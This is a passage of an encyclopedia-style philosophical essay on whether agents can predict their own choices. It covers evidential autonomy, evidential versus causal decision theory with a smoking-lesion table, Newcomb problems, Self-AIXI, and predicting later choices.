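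There are also cases where no definite prediction an agent makes about her own choice would come true. Suppose the commuter will do the opposite of whatever she predicts, so that she cycles if she predicts the bus and vice versa. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the general claim that one can't always predict a free agent, even with full information about her and even if she never decides at random. Whether the commuter can be predicted depends on who makes the prediction. Her colleague can predict her correctly if he keeps quiet, because she reacts only to her own forecast. If she tosses a coin whenever she thinks the options equally likely, she can also correctly forecast a 50 per cent chance of each.

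Liu and Price argue that Joyce and his opponents disagree mostly about words. Ramsey would say that the commuter forms an intention to cycle and then believes that she will, while Joyce would say that the intention includes the belief. Both hold that her view of her present choice need not follow ordinary evidence. Joyce stated this in 2007 as the *evidential autonomy thesis*, that a rational agent may, while deliberating, ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do.

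Liu and Price explain this by how people answer questions about their own minds. If someone asks the commuter whether she believes it is raining, she looks at the weather rather than examining her beliefs. In the same way, if someone asks whether she will cycle today, she can answer by considering whether to cycle, without consulting her record of past mornings. But this does not settle the dispute.

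An agent may be allowed to ignore its record of past choices without being forbidden to have a probability for its next one. Vavova states the thesis as a rule about what an agent may take into account while deliberating, and the commuter could follow that rule while still knowing that she usually takes the bus.

### Treating one's own act as evidence

Two theories of rational choice differ over whether an agent should condition on her own act or intervene on it. In *evidential decision theory*, she chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed, as Meulemans and colleagues put it. In *causal decision theory*, she chooses the act that would bring about the best results. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal value of an act A as

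U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K),

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things she cares about depend on what she does, and u is the value of doing A if K is true. The evidential value replaces P(K) with P(K | A).

The usual illustration is an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless. Twenty per cent of people have a lesion that makes them likely to smoke and gives half of them cancer. Nobody else gets cancer. Eighty per cent of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Suppose someone assigns a utility of 1 to smoking and −10 to cancer.

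| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the lesion, conditioning on the act | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Evidential value | −1.50 | −0.29 |
| Probability of the lesion, intervening on the act | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Causal value | 0 | −1.00 |

Under evidential decision theory, she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, but under causal decision theory she should smoke, because abstaining would not change whether she has it.

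Defenders of evidential decision theory can reply that she often already has the evidence her choice would provide. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving, and she has noticed her own craving. Her choice then provides no further evidence about the lesion, and smoking is rational under both theories. Rabinowicz reports a related defence by Ellery Eells, in which an agent's growing awareness of how likely she is to choose each option makes the choice itself less informative. This defence requires the agent to assign probabilities to her own options, which Spohn and Levi reject.

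Levi thinks the conflict between the two theories depends on a mistake. The figures for the lesion and for smoking in each group imply that she will smoke with probability 0.32, and he thinks she cannot use such a figure while deciding. He makes this argument about Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice and arranged the rewards accordingly. Joyce replies that nothing in causal decision theory forces agents to predict their own acts, and the causal values above use only the 0.20. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, also argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her act that outweighs the old correlations. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and that evidential decision theory gets them wrong.

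The embedded agents cooperate with their copies in a prisoner's dilemma because they reason evidentially. *Causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2016) sets out the causal objection that an agent's choice does not affect its copy's choice, so the agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does.

Self-AIXI is harder to classify, because one equation in Catt and colleagues' original paper conflicts with the rest. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this equation does not update the self-model on the action under consideration. They say this would make Self-AIXI a causal rather than evidential decision theorist for one step, which Catt and colleagues probably did not intend.

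The two definitions can lead to opposite choices at the fork. Suppose again that a steady agent goes right at the start 90 per cent of the time and a careless one 50 per cent, and that the agent gives a weight of 0.4 to the hypothesis that it is steady. Without the update, going right is worth 0.4, so the agent goes left, which is worth 0.5. With the update, going right is evidence of being steady and raises the weight to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.30), or about 0.55. Going right is then worth more than going left, so the agent goes right.

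### Present and later choices

Most defenders of the strong thesis apply it only to the choice an agent is making now. Levi's argument from control supports this limit, because the commuter can't settle tomorrow's journey today by choosing it together with a bet. Spohn once considered extending the thesis to later choices, but by 1999 he allowed an agent to have probabilities for them. The philosopher Frederic Schick still applied the weak version to future options, arguing that people can agonise over them in advance.

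The claim that such probabilities are useless is false for choices the agent will make later. Rabinowicz describes a game in which a player, here called Anna, can stop at once, so that she and Ben get 9 each, or continue. If she continues, Ben can stop, and both get nothing, or pass the move back to her. She then chooses between 10 each and nothing. Anna has to predict this final choice to make her first move well, because even if she is sure that Ben will pass the move back, she should continue only if she is more than 90 per cent confident that she will choose the 10.

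Epistemic freedom doesn't help Anna predict her later move, because Joyce limits it to acts that the agent is currently deliberating about. She has to judge that move by the evidence, much as she would judge Ben's. The errors of the model in the three-cards game and of Self-AIXI at the fork also concerned later actions, so Spohn's and Levi's arguments would not have ruled out the forecasts that caused those errors.

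Treating one's later conduct as a plain fact can become a way to avoid responsibility for it. Suppose the commuter could promise to attend an early meeting that she can reach only by bicycle. If she expects to take the bus, she has a reason not to promise, but she could also use the forecast as an excuse, as though cycling were not up to her. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds no good argument for a complete ban on using such forecasts, but holds that what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do still matters to someone who expects to fall short.

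An agent who can't tell a present choice from a later one can't predict the later one separately. In a puzzle called the absentminded driver, a man drives along a road with two identical exits and can't remember at either one whether he has already passed the other. To decide whether to turn off, he needs to estimate what he would do at the next exit. He knows he would have the same beliefs there and reason in the same way, so, as Rabinowicz observes, his estimate applies equally to the choice he is making now.
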